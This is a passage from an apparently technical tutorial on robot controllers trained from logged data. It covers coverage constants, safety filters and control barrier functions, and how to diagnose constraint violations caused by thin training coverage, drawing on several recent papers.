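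Van der Laan and Kallus prove that if the family of models contains the true ratio and the data are unlimited, the error, measured by KL divergence, falls to at most γ times its previous value in each round. Each round is an ordinary fitting problem, so an engineer can use neural networks or decision trees. With limited data, their error bound has a constant that can grow as a power of e^(2R), where R is the furthest the logarithm of a fitted ratio may be from its average. A ratio of 5,000 needs an R of at least 8.5, which makes e^(2R) at least about 25 million. The bound therefore guarantees very little for a cell as thin as the fast one, although the actual error could be much smaller.

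The log must also contain the actions the new controller would take. If the old driver never braked hard at 2 m/s, no recorded step shows the result. Van der Laan and Kallus offer a variant that follows the new controller only until the first state-action pair that the log doesn't cover, and it uses a learned classifier to identify those pairs. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every run reached an uncovered pair at step 100, the method would discard 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, of the discounted visits.

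We can bound the band's share of visits using the discarded part of the runs. Suppose the covered part puts 3 per cent of all discounted visits in the band and the method discards 10 per cent. The true share then lies between 3 per cent, if none of the discarded visits would have been in the band, and 13 per cent, if all of them would have been.

Evidence suggests that estimates of this general kind need checking before use. In *Geometric Time Score Estimators*, Venugopal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing methods for estimating how likely a policy is to visit a given future state after a given action. They used problems where they could compute the right answer. On the first, a five-step walk on a plane with 20,000 recorded runs, the three best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true densities, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

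In a larger maze, the methods ranked 16 actions by how likely each was to lead to a goal. The best rank correlation was 0.56 for nearby goals and 0.30 for distant ones, which tend to be rarer in the data. A method that classifies states also reached 0.56 for nearby goals but only 0.14 for distant ones. Another method, which generates future states and computes their density, had tied for the best result on the small problem but failed to converge in the maze.

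Venugopal and colleagues were introducing a competing method, which scored 0.63 and 0.55, and they did not include the DICE family or fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation among the seven. Ranking 16 actions from the same state is also harder than telling whether a controller visits the band often or rarely. Their results are still a reason for caution about the size of an estimated ratio, because a method can rank the densities correctly while getting every one wrong by a factor of ten. If the new controller can be run in a simulator, it is better to do that and count the steps it spends in the band. If not, the engineer can first test the estimator on an older controller whose visits are known.

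### The coverage constant

The coverage constant C compares training with real use. It is the smallest number for which

deployment share of E ≤ C × training share of E

holds for every set of states E. C can't be less than 1, because the set of all states has a share of 1 in both distributions. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning also call it the concentrability coefficient, and they use it to convert an average error on the training data into a limit on the average error in use.

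The visitation ratio from a boundary-focused test is not an estimate of C. Suppose that in real use 1 per cent of the braking robot's episodes enter the band and a tenth of those are fast, so 0.1 per cent of all episodes reach the fast cell. In training, one episode in 5,000 did, or 0.02 per cent. If the episodes are similar in length, real use visits the cell about 5 times as often as training did, so C is at least about 5. The test visits the cell 5,000 times as often as training did because of how it was designed, and quoting that ratio would exaggerate the gap between training and real use a thousandfold.

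A single state that the robot visits in deployment but never visited in training makes C infinite. If one deployed robot in a thousand sometimes reverses toward the wall and the training data contain no reversing, no finite C satisfies the inequality for the set of reversing states, however rare or harmless the reversing is. A robot that parks in a new charging bay also has an infinite C if the bay never appeared in training.

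We also can't calculate C directly from a log. A log is a finite list of points, and a robot will almost never return to exactly the same position and speed, so every new state would count as unvisited. Estimating C therefore requires dividing the states into cells or fitting a density, and using smaller cells can raise the estimate but never lower it.

### Limiting the chance of reaching uncovered states

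Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an alternative that remains useful when C is infinite. In this theoretical setting, an agent plans with a model of its environment trained on data from another policy. Suwandi measures coverage by the same kind of maximum ratio, taken over complete histories of actions and observations. That maximum is also infinite if even one history is unvisited.

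Instead of the maximum, Suwandi chooses a threshold c of at least 1 and defines δ(c) as the probability that an episode ever reaches a history and action that deployment visits more than c times as often as training did. For any event, such as a collision, the learned model's probability differs from the true one by at most

δ(c) + √(0.35 c η).

Here η is the model's average prediction error on the training distribution, a KL divergence in bits summed over an episode, and 0.35 is half the natural logarithm of 2. (The "true" probability refers to the case of a single real environment. Suwandi's theorem also covers a mixture of possible ones.)

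A larger c leaves fewer histories above the threshold but increases the square-root term. The table shows this for an invented robot with η = 0.0001.

| Threshold c | Chance of reaching a ratio above c | Square-root term | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The best of the three limits is 4.9 percentage points. If the learned model predicts a collision in 1 per cent of episodes, the true rate could be as high as 5.9 per cent.

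The argument for the theorem uses a hybrid environment that behaves like the real one until the episode first reaches a poorly covered history, and like the learned model from then on. The hybrid and real environments can produce different episodes only if the episode reaches such a history, which happens with probability δ(c). The hybrid and the learned model differ only on histories that training covered to within a factor of c, so the training error limits that difference. Because δ(c) enters the bound once per episode, a robot that stays in a poorly covered region for 100 steps adds the same amount to the bound as one that enters it for a single step.

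Suwandi also proves that neither term can be dropped. For δ(c), the example is a policy that, with probability q, takes an action absent from training. The learned model has zero training error because it was never tested on that action, but it mispredicts the average reward by exactly q.

For a robot, the natural adaptation is to count the deployed episodes that enter any cell whose ratio exceeds c. In the braking example, c = 3 would include the fast cell, which 0.1 per cent of episodes enter. This number is easier to interpret than an infinite C, and a harmless but rare gap adds little to it. Suwandi's theorem doesn't cover the adaptation, though, because a cell combines many different histories. The theorem also concerns agents that plan with a learned model, so it gives no direct guarantee for a cloned controller. Suwandi does not claim that δ(c) can be estimated from an arbitrary finite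 dataset, and the cell count has the same problem because it relies on training shares as uncertain as the one fast episode in 5,000.

### Measuring a coverage constant on trained controllers

Few robotics papers try to measure C, but *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) does so for teams of simulated robots that must avoid each other. The researchers train the controller with a safety filter and then remove the filter. The filter leaves few near-collision states in the recorded data, so they create such states artificially and train the controller to copy the filter's outputs there. Their C compares, at each time step, the states the robots reach without the filter to a mixture of recorded, slightly altered and artificial states.

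They need C to limit the probability of a collision, and their proof uses less than the full definition. It needs only one kind of error to carry over from the mixture to deployment. That error is the residual, the amount by which the controller's action breaks the filter's rule, which is zero when the filter would have allowed the action. The weaker condition is

average squared residual in deployment ≤ C × average squared residual on the mixture.

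For each trained controller, they ran 100 simulated episodes without the filter and recorded every residual. They also rebuilt the mixture as in training and computed the residuals on it. They then took the smallest C that satisfied the condition over windows of 50 steps (2.5 seconds). The table gives the results for controllers trained with their method and tested on the same kinds of scene as in training.

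| Constraint | Commands set velocity | Commands set acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and obstacle or wall | at most 0.83 | at most 0.04 |
| Robot and robot | up to 8 | up to 0.18 |

Three of the four values are below 1, which is impossible under the full definition of C. They are ratios of average errors, so a value below 1 means that the controllers broke the filter's rule less in deployment than on the mixture. It doesn't show that the mixture contains every kind of state the robots reached. Suwandi proves that the maximum ratio is the smallest constant that works for every possible pattern of errors, so a smaller one can suffice for a particular pattern.

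The values for acceleration commands are probably also low because the artificial states include approaches that no permitted acceleration could stop, as Gadipudi and colleagues report. Even the filter's outputs break the rule in these states. These violations dominate the average residual on the mixture, which stays between 1.15 and 1.25 m/s² however well the controller copies the filter. The unrecoverable states therefore increase the right-hand side of the condition and reduce the C it requires. Recomputing the ratio without them would show how much they contribute to the low value of 0.04.

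The constant also changes with the situation. For one controller that outputs velocity commands, the typical residual was about 0.05 m/s both on the training mixture and in deployment with five robots. With 16 robots and the same training mixture, the deployed residual rose to 0.17 m/s. Squaring the ratio of these rounded figures gives a C of roughly 12 for the larger team, averaged over whole episodes.

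Even a very bad controller can have a small C. Gadipudi and colleagues also audited a network that they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the filter, but without the artificial states. Its typical residual was 0.78 m/s on the mixture and 0.13 m/s in deployment, which implies a C of about 0.03, yet it collided in all 100 of its episodes. C was small because the error on the mixture was so large. An engineer who reports such a constant should therefore also give the two average errors and the counts of states that the constant leaves out.

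## How thin coverage turns into constraint violations

A robot in a thinly covered state breaks a constraint only if it takes a wrong action when the remaining margin is too small to absorb the error. Wrong actions are more likely in these states, partly because the training loss gives them little weight and partly because the controller's own errors lead the robot into them. A safety filter can make this worse by hiding mistakes during training or by pushing the robot into new states afterwards.

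### Rare states have little weight in the training loss

Behaviour cloning lowers the average error over the recorded steps, so a state's influence on that average is proportional to its training share. The braking robot's log had 1,000,000 steps, with only 20 in the fast part of the near-constraint band. Suppose that the cloned controller's acceleration is typically off by 0.1 m/s², which gives a mean squared error of 0.01. In the fast cell, however, it accelerates at 2 m/s² when it should brake at 2 m/s². The error there is 4 m/s², its square is 16, and the 20 steps raise the average by

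20 × 16 / 1,000,000 = 0.00032,

or about 3 per cent. Two training runs with different random starting weights can easily differ by that much. Yet this controller would hit the wall every time it entered the fast cell.

Held-out data are unlikely to reveal the error, because they come from the same log. If an engineer holds out a random tenth of the 5,000 episodes, the only episode with fast steps has a 10 per cent chance of being included.

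A network can act correctly in rare states despite their low weight. The right action near the wall is to brake fully at any speed, so a network that learned this at 1 m/s might also do it at 2 m/s. Errors are more likely where the right action changes abruptly, as when a robot should pass an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from a position a few centimetres away.

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that when collisions are rare, the policy seldom experiences the consequences of unsafe actions, which makes training slow and unstable. They add a reward term based on a control barrier function, so the policy gets a safety signal at ordinary steps, not only when it crashes.

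### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

The robot in the corridor drifted because one small steering error took it to a position that the demonstrator never visited. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how fast such errors can add up. Suppose a cloned controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in states covered by the demonstrations. In the worst case, the robot never returns to covered states after its first mistake, and every later step is also a mistake. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can then reach about εT²/2, which is 20 when ε = 0.001 and T = 200. If the robot returned to covered states immediately after each mistake, the expected number would be 0.2.

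In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner controls the robot, an expert labels the states it visits with the correct actions, and the engineer adds these examples to the data and retrains. This cycle repeats several times, so the training error is then measured on the learner's own states. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T².

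DAgger requires running an imperfect controller, which is dangerous on a real robot near a limit but much easier in simulation. Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) used DAgger in *HULK* to combine two specialist controllers for a humanoid robot into one, with the specialists as the experts.

A controller trained behind a safety filter can drift outside its training data once an engineer removes the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues prove, for robots whose commands set their velocity, that the robot follows the same path with and without the filter until the controller first proposes an action that the filter would change. The unfiltered robot then enters states that the filter kept out of the training data.

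### Why an error costs more near the constraint

The control barrier condition lets the margin h shrink at a rate of at most αh, so for a robot whose commands set its velocity, the residual is the excess over that rate:

residual = max(0, −dh/dt − αh).

Suppose that α is 0.5 per second and that the controller targets half the permitted speed, but the gripper descends 3 centimetres per second too fast. At 40 centimetres above the table, the permitted speed is 20 centimetres per second. The gripper descends at 13 instead of 10, so the residual is zero. At 4 centimetres, the permitted speed is 2 centimetres per second. The gripper descends at 4 instead of 1, so the residual is 2. The same error makes the gripper exceed the permitted speed only near the table, where that speed is low.

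Gadipudi and colleagues prove how residuals affect the margin over time. If Δt is the length of a time step and ν is the residual, then

next margin ≥ (1 − αΔt) × current margin − Δt × ν.

With no residual, the margin loses at most a fixed fraction of its value per step and never falls below zero. Each residual ν can lower it by up to Δt × ν, but the effect of that loss shrinks by the same fraction at every later step. In the experiments with velocity commands, α is 3 per second and there are 20 steps per second, so a loss keeps 85 per cent of its effect after one step and less than 4 per cent after one second. A constant residual ν cannot push the margin below −ν/α, however long the robot runs.

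Gadipudi and colleagues build in a buffer by setting h to zero when the robot is still 7.5 centimetres from an obstacle. The robot would have to exceed the permitted approach speed by at least 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 m/s at some step before it could touch the obstacle.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's worst case because the limit of −ν/α holds only if the residuals stay below ν in every state the robot reaches. An error that leads to unfamiliar states can make the next residual larger, and training does not directly limit residuals there.

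Errors are harder to correct on the braking robot than on the gripper. The gripper can rise to regain its margin, whereas full braking only keeps the braking robot's margin constant. Until the robot stops, every late or weak braking command permanently reduces that margin.

### Value estimates for actions that the data lack

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks. The critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state, and the actor learns to choose actions to which the critic gives high estimates. The critic learns only from recorded actions, so its estimates for other actions are extrapolations, and the actor tends to pick the ones that are too high. If ten untried actions are equally good and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 on average.

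The error then spreads, because the training target for one step usually includes the critic's estimate for the next step. An overrated action therefore raises the estimates for the states that lead to it.

A robot that keeps collecting data can correct this by trying the overrated action and failing, which is impossible with a fixed log. If the braking robot's log contains only full braking for the state at 2 m/s with 5 centimetres of margin, the critic has to extrapolate the value of coasting there. Further from the wall, coasting earned a high reward because it saved time, and the critic may extend that estimate to the near-constraint state. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the estimates for actions absent from the log. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids it by training the critic only on recorded actions.

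Safety critics can fail in the same way. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) built a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their critic uses camera images and a learned world model to estimate how close each action brings the robot to a spill. The usual method trains this critic on the behaviour of a safety policy, which is trained only to avoid spills and might never grasp the bag. At deployment, the filter uses the critic to evaluate the actions of a task policy that does grasp it.

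To fix this, they filled half the replay buffer with the task policy's trajectories. They tested the filters by making the arm lift the bag along a diagonal path that always spilled the sweets without a filter. The filter whose critic had seen only the safety policy's behaviour let through erratic movements and spilled the sweets in 20 per cent of trials, more often than the filter trained on mixed data. They plot ten trajectories for each method, so 20 per cent may mean only two spills. Their main result, a rise in safe task completion from 38 to 80 per cent, comes from another experiment, which did not vary the mix of data.

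A count of states can miss this gap because the gap is in the actions. The safety policy could spend thousands of steps close to a spill without ever trying to lift the bag, and the near-constraint cells would still look full. A count for a safety critic should therefore also include the actions taken in each cell.

### A training filter hides the cost of unsafe proposals

A filter that corrects actions during training can make unsafe proposals look harmless. At a height of 10 centimetres, the gripper's filter permits a descent of up to 5 centimetres per second. If the controller proposes 6, 20 or 50, the filter executes 5 every time, with the same reward and next state, so nothing in the data shows that 50 is worse than 6. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

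A training algorithm can treat the safety filter as part of the environment or build it into the controller and differentiate through it. In the first design, the critic has to learn the filter's effect from the outcomes. In the second, the gradient has no component in the direction of the correction, because pushing an unsafe proposal further in that direction doesn't change the executed action. Aliasing, where the filter maps different proposals to the same action, did more harm to the second design in experiments comparing the two. A common remedy is to penalise the size of the correction, so that a proposal of 50 is penalised more than a proposal of 6 even if both lead to the same action.

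Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested how well such a penalty prepares a controller to work without its filter. They trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight with the filter on, using four penalty strengths, and tested each controller with and without the filter. The return measures how closely the drone follows the path, with a maximum of 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
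|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The four drone controllers look almost equally good with the filter on, but the two with weak penalties can barely follow the path without it. With a penalty weight of 10, removing the filter preserves the average return, but the spread between runs more than triples. Every controller violates its constraints when the filter is off, although stronger penalties reduce the number of violations.

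Yang, Werner and colleagues combine a training filter with their barrier reward so that the controller can run without a filter after training. They tested this approach on a humanoid robot that avoids obstacles and climbs stairs. Dang and colleagues adopted it to help a humanoid keep its balance while carrying loads.

The simpler solution is to keep the filter on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, pairs each policy with the same filter in training and deployment. It calls this critical because the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training behind a filter need not limit the performance of the filtered controller. With the filter on, action aliasing mainly affects how quickly and how well the policy learns. It becomes a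 safety problem if the deployed controller has no filter, or has one that permits actions the training filter would have corrected.

### A learned filter changes the states it has to judge

When engineers can't write down a control barrier function, they can train a network to act as one and use it to filter the robot's actions. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that changing the robot's actions also changes the states it visits. The filter then has to evaluate states that differ from those it was trained on. An engineer could repeatedly run the filter, label the new states as safe or unsafe, and retrain until the training states match the visited ones, but each round risks real collisions.

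Researchers trained filters from fixed logs and applied each one to five controllers in two simulated locomotion tasks. The robots had to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. The cost measures how badly they broke the limit, and a value below 1 counts as safe. On Swimmer, a standard learned filter raised the average cost from 1.49 to 2.34. The increase came from two of the five controllers, both of which were already unsafe without the filter. The other three stayed the same or improved slightly.

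The same kind of filter lowered the average cost on the other robot, Hopper, from 0.74 to 0.39. Tabbara and Sibai suggest, as a possible explanation, that the filter causes a larger shift on Swimmer.

The paper's own method adds a term to the training loss that lowers the safety scores of states reached by randomly chosen actions, so the filter steers the robot back toward states in the log. It cut the average cost on Swimmer to 0.59 and reduced the reward by only about 6 per cent. This supports the idea that unfamiliar states were part of the problem, although a more cautious filter might also help for other reasons.

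Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe can produce a filter that performs badly. Tabbara and Sibai also tested a method that generates states by taking actions that were unlikely in the log, then labels those states unsafe. In a navigation task with many closely spaced trajectories, the generated states overlapped with states that the log marked as safe. With the resulting filter, the robot reached its goal in only about 6 per cent of runs on average, and under one of the three controllers it collided in every run.

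A filter can also push the controller it protects into unfamiliar states, as happened with Huang and colleagues' robot arms. Nakamura and colleagues report the same effect for one starting position of the bag. Their best filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 60 per cent of trials, partly because the filter sometimes moved it into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

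### Distilling the filter into the controller

Gadipudi and colleagues designed a training method to address action aliasing and missing near-collision states. They simulated teams of disc-shaped robots with a radius of 15 centimetres in a 10-metre square arena with round obstacles. In the training scenes, the robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side, so they all cross near the middle.

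A central filter prevents collisions during training, but it needs every robot's state and proposed action. For 20 robots, its calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, about a third of the time between commands. Each robot's own controller takes 0.6 milliseconds. The aim was therefore to train controllers that work without the filter.

The first of the method's two parts trains the controller with IQL on the actions that the filter executed, so it never has to estimate the value of an unsafe proposed action. Training gives more weight to steps with a high estimated advantage and to steps where the filter intervened.

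The second part, distillation, trains the controller to copy the filter's outputs on the mixture of states used to measure C. Each update uses 256 states, of which 40 per cent come from the replay buffer, 30 per cent are slightly altered and 30 per cent are synthetic. The synthetic states place robots close to obstacles, walls or each other and moving toward them. A simple controller proposes an action toward the goal, the filter corrects it, and the learned controller trains on the corrected action. The filter only has to calculate the correction, so no robot needs to drive into these states.

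Gadipudi and colleagues trained five versions to measure what each part contributes, using three robots, four obstacles and acceleration commands. Two versions replaced IQL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose critic, unlike IQL's, evaluates unrecorded actions. They tested each version without the filter, first in the training scenes and then with 16 robots and two obstacles. Each figure averages 100 episodes from each of three training runs.

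| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Collisions are the percentage of episodes with at least one collision, and goals are the percentage of robots that reached theirs.

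SAC and IQL both trained with a filter that blocked collisions, but SAC collided about 12 times as often as IQL in the training scenes. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to action aliasing, which they expect to make SAC's critic overrate unsafe proposed actions. Measuring coverage by states alone would probably have missed most of this difference.

With 16 robots, both versions without distillation collided in every episode. The buffers came from three-robot scenes and had no examples of crowded near-collisions. Distillation reduced the collision rate to 13.0 per cent with SAC and 7.0 per cent with IQL. Distillation alone reduced it to 2.0 per cent, but fewer robots reached their goals because nothing in its training rewarded progress beyond the simple controller's. Giving the reward-based part more weight increased the share of goals reached in the training scenes, but it also increased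 collisions in the 16-robot scenes.

The ablation is strong evidence that the controller needed supervision beyond its buffer. It does not isolate the effect of coverage, because distillation adds near-collision states and also supplies the filter's action for every state, including those already in the buffer. Distilling only on buffer states would separate the two effects. Gadipudi and colleagues also infer from how the filter works, without counting, that the buffer lacked near-collision states. The results of no collisions in 300 episodes would also be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1 per cent, if the episodes were independent.

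Further tests support the full method. When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the team recorded no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six combinations of scene and command type. For comparison, the team's own implementation of CBF-RL, which Yang, Werner and colleagues designed for single robots, collided in 44 per cent of episodes in the hardest setting. In flights with three or five small drones, the distilled controllers reached all their goals without contact in 17 of 18 attempts.

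### From the training loss to a collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the probability of a collision using the distillation loss, which measures the average squared difference between the controller's action and the filter's. The residual at a state is at most the difference between the two actions there, multiplied by √2 for constraints between two robots, plus any amount by which the filter's own action violates the constraint. For robots with velocity commands inside the safe set, the filter's own violation is zero.

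More data cannot remove all of the difference between a robot's action and the central filter's. When two robots approach each other, the action the filter computes for one depends on what the other intends to do, which a robot with only local sensors can't know. The robots can still avoid a collision without matching the filter if each keeps its own share of the violation small enough.

The next step uses the margin inequality above. Let ρ be the buffer, the distance that remains before contact when h = 0. A collision requires the recent residuals, with older ones counting less, to add up to more than ρ. On average, the squared total is at most the mean squared residual in deployment divided by α². The coverage constant C then replaces the mean in deployment with C times the mean on the distillation states. Finally, Markov's inequality limits the probability that a quantity exceeds a threshold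 to its average divided by that threshold. Together these give, for one constraint at one time step,

collision probability ≤ C × mean squared residual / (αρ)².

Suppose that α is 1 per second, ρ is 0.1 metres and the mean squared residual is 10⁻⁶ m²/s², which corresponds to a typical residual of 1 millimetre per second. Then (αρ)² is 0.01, and the limit per step is 0.001 with C = 10 and 0.5 with C = 5,000. In the proof, the limit for a whole episode is the sum of the limits for each step. Over 200 steps, that sum is 0.2 with C = 10, but with C = 5,000 it is 100, which is too large to rule anything out.

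The 5,000 is the visitation ratio of the fast cell in the braking robot's test, not an estimate of its C. The calculation uses nothing else from the braking robot, because the proof covers single-integrator dynamics, where commands set velocity, and this robot's commands set acceleration. For acceleration commands, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a weaker result with an extra error term. In a deliberately difficult simulated approach, the robot lost 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre buffer, so they rely on measured collisions for this case.

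Even where the proof applies, the limit can be far above the true rate. For a team of five robots with velocity commands, the typical residual on the distillation states was 0.05 m/s. With α = 3, ρ = 0.075 and a measured C of at most 0.83 for obstacles, the limit is about 0.04 per step. The sum of the per-step limits exceeds 1 after 25 steps, so it gives no information about a whole episode, which can last 1,000 steps. Collisions occurred in 0.7 per cent of episodes.

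The training loss was more useful for ranking controllers. Across 21 policies with velocity commands, the rank correlation between the loss and the collision rate was 0.86. Some of those policies were not trained to imitate the filter, which probably made them easier to rank than similar controllers would be.

A controller with a large C can still avoid violations. If the braking robot's controller brakes fully and on time whenever it enters the fast cell, the robot will stop before the wall, even if real use visits that cell 5,000 times as often as the training data did. Violations are also possible when C is small. With C = 1, α = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a typical residual of 0.1 m/s, the formula gives a limit of 1, which does not rule them out.

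## Deciding whether thin coverage caused a failure

Suppose the braking robot's log of 1,000 runs contains one fast approach to the wall, and the trained controller collides in 50 of 100 fast test starts. Thin coverage may have caused the collisions, but these two numbers are not enough to establish that. Drivers avoid fast approaches because they are dangerous, and fast approaches would still be dangerous if the log contained a thousand of them. Before recording more, an engineer should check whether something other than the data would have caused the same collisions.

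### Rival explanations and their signs

The table lists the main explanations for a collision in a boundary-focused test, with the sign of each and a check that helps confirm it.

| Explanation | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | Collisions cluster where training runs are few, among starts of equal difficulty | Adding runs there reduces the collisions |
| Fitting or sampling error | Collisions also occur where training runs are plentiful | Longer training or a different way of drawing actions changes the rate, with the same data |
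| Unrecoverable start | Every controller collides | Full braking from the start also collides |
| Wrong margin | Full braking collides from starts with a positive margin | Recomputing the margin from measured braking changes its sign |
| Perception error | The estimated distance is wrong before the command is | A simple braking rule succeeds with the true distance and fails with the estimate |
| Actuator limits | The robot slows less than the controller commands | Commanded and measured deceleration differ |

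Fitting error remains even when the training data contain the situation. The network may be too small, or two demonstrators may have passed an obstacle on opposite sides, so that the average of their actions leads into it. Sampling error affects controllers that draw each action at random from a learned distribution. The average action can be safe while an occasional draw breaks the constraint, so repeated runs from the same start can end differently even in a deterministic simulator.

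Unrecoverable starts, wrong margins and actuator limits often occur together. For example, weaker braking on a wet floor makes a start unrecoverable even though its margin is positive, and more demonstrations would not help in that case. Unrecoverable starts and weak actuators can be ruled out as causes if the robot can stop immediately and the obstacles are fixed.

A margin can also be wrong because, like plain distance, it ignores the robot's inertia. The tutorial *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026; not the Kim who wrote *ROBOGATE*) treats such a margin as only a candidate barrier function until someone has verified the barrier condition under the robot's real motor limits. Suppose a filter lets the braking robot approach a wall at a speed, in metres per second, of up to three times its distance in metres. The robot may then travel at 2 m/s when it is 67 centimetres from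 the wall, although it needs a full metre to stop. A controller that copied this filter perfectly would hit the wall, however many such states its training data held.

### Plotting failure rate against training count

A diagnosis starts by plotting each cell's test failure rate against the number of separate training runs that entered the cell. In the braking robot's log, at least 350 runs entered the slow part of the 10-centimetre band, fewer than 20 entered the medium part and one entered the fast part. Suppose 100 test starts in each part gave 2, 15 and 50 collisions respectively. The failure rate then rises as the number of runs falls, which is the pattern thin coverage would produce.

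Higher speed would also cause more collisions, because the same delay in reacting uses up more margin. If tests start at points spread evenly over the band, a controller that always brakes 0.05 seconds late would collide in a fifth of them at 0.4 m/s and in all of them at 2 m/s. These rates would be the same even if every part of the band had 1,000 training runs.

The comparison is more informative between cells that are equally difficult but have different counts. Suppose the warehouse has two loading bays with the same floor and kind of wall, and drivers used the east bay in 300 runs and the west bay in 10. If the controller collides far more often in the west bay from the same speeds and margins, physics can't be the cause, although a difference in how the two walls look to the sensors could be. If the two collision rates are about equal, either ten runs were enough for this manoeuvre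 or both bays share some other fault.

The analyst also has to choose which state's cell to assign a failure to, and the one that matters is where the controller gave its first wrong command. For the braking robot, that is the first step at which the controller commanded too little braking. A robot may start in a familiar state, make a small error, drift for a second through unfamiliar states and hit something in a place full of old crash data. Assigning that failure to the starting cell or the point of impact could make the training data look adequate.

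### Running a reference controller from the same starts

The reference controller used to check whether a start is recoverable can also help to separate the other explanations. It must run from the same starts, on the same floor, with the same delay between command and braking. For the braking robot, a suitable reference is a rule that brakes fully whenever the computed margin is below 12 centimetres. Every start in the band is below that threshold, so the rule brakes at once if its readings are correct.

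Suppose the learned controller collided in 67 of 300 tests. The engineer reruns those 67 starts with the reference rule, first with the true distance and speed and then with the robot's own sensor estimates. The rule collides in 9 cases when it uses the true values. Those starts were unrecoverable on this floor, and the engineer can check the log of measured deceleration to see whether weak brakes were the reason. The rule collides in another 14 cases only when it uses the sensor estimates, which suggests a perception problem.

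In the remaining 44 cases, the brakes and sensor readings were good enough for a simple rule to stop the robot, so the fault lies in the learned controller. The controller may also be at fault in the other 23 cases, because it might have braked too late even on a dry floor with perfect sensors.

This test can't separate thin coverage from fitting error, so the engineer should next compare the controller's output with the recorded action on the near-constraint steps in its training data. If the output is wrong there, the network failed to learn correct actions that were in the data. Those steps may have had too little weight in the loss, or there may be another reason. Retraining with more weight on them would help to tell. If the output is right on the recorded steps but wrong at states between them, missing examples are the more likely cause.

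A controller that reads camera images has no input for the true distance, so the perception check needs another form. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a monitor for robot arms that predicts failure by combining three scores: how well the camera sees the target object, how closely the policy's internal encoding of the image resembles its encodings of the demonstration images, and how well the gripper lines up with a feasible grasp. An analyst could also read the scores separately. A poor view of the object just before the error suggests a perception problem, whereas an image unlike the demonstrations suggests a coverage problem.

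Neither sign is conclusive. Ahmed and Begum note that the gripper unavoidably hides the object during a grasp, so their monitor learns to give visibility less weight near contact. An image can also look familiar while the arm is moving at a speed that appears in no demonstration.

### Retraining at a fixed data budget

The strongest check changes the mix of training data and keeps everything else the same. The engineer replaces 100 ordinary runs in a 1,000-run dataset with 100 fast approaches, because adding them would also increase the amount of data. They then train one controller on each dataset, with the same settings and number of updates, and run both from the same list of starts.

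Two controllers are not enough, because networks that start from different random weights can behave differently near the limit. With five training runs per dataset, the engineer can compare the difference in results between datasets with the spread within each one. The tests are also noisy. If each controller is tested from 100 starts in the fast cell and collisions fall from 50 to 35, the drop is 15 percentage points, which is only about twice its standard error of 7 points.

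Testing several amounts of added data is more informative than testing one. The engineer could add 10, 30 and 100 fast approaches to the training data and check whether collisions fall steadily, and only in the cells that received data. If collisions fall equally in cells that received none, the added runs probably improved the controller generally. If the collision rate is still 50 per cent after 100 runs, the engineer should return to the other explanations.

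Removing data can show whether thin coverage would cause failures in a well-covered cell, without any new recording near the limit. The fast cell has only one run to remove, but the slow cell has hundreds. The engineer can replace all but 10 of the slow cell's runs with ordinary driving, retrain, and see whether slow collisions rise above 2 per cent. If they do, this controller needs more than 10 examples of the manoeuvre, and thin coverage becomes a more likely cause of failures in the other thin cells.

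The added runs contain actions as well as states, so if retraining on them succeeds, that doesn't show that having too few states was the whole problem. The same is true of distilling a safety filter.

### Failures where the data are dense

Some controllers fail even when they start from states in their training data. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 2,699 short demonstrations of 147 simulated subtasks, such as picking up a stapler. They then ran it alone from five of its training start poses in each subtask. It failed in 6.8 per cent of 735 trials in the clean scenes used for training, and in 10.2 per cent of trials in scenes with new textures, lighting and clutter.

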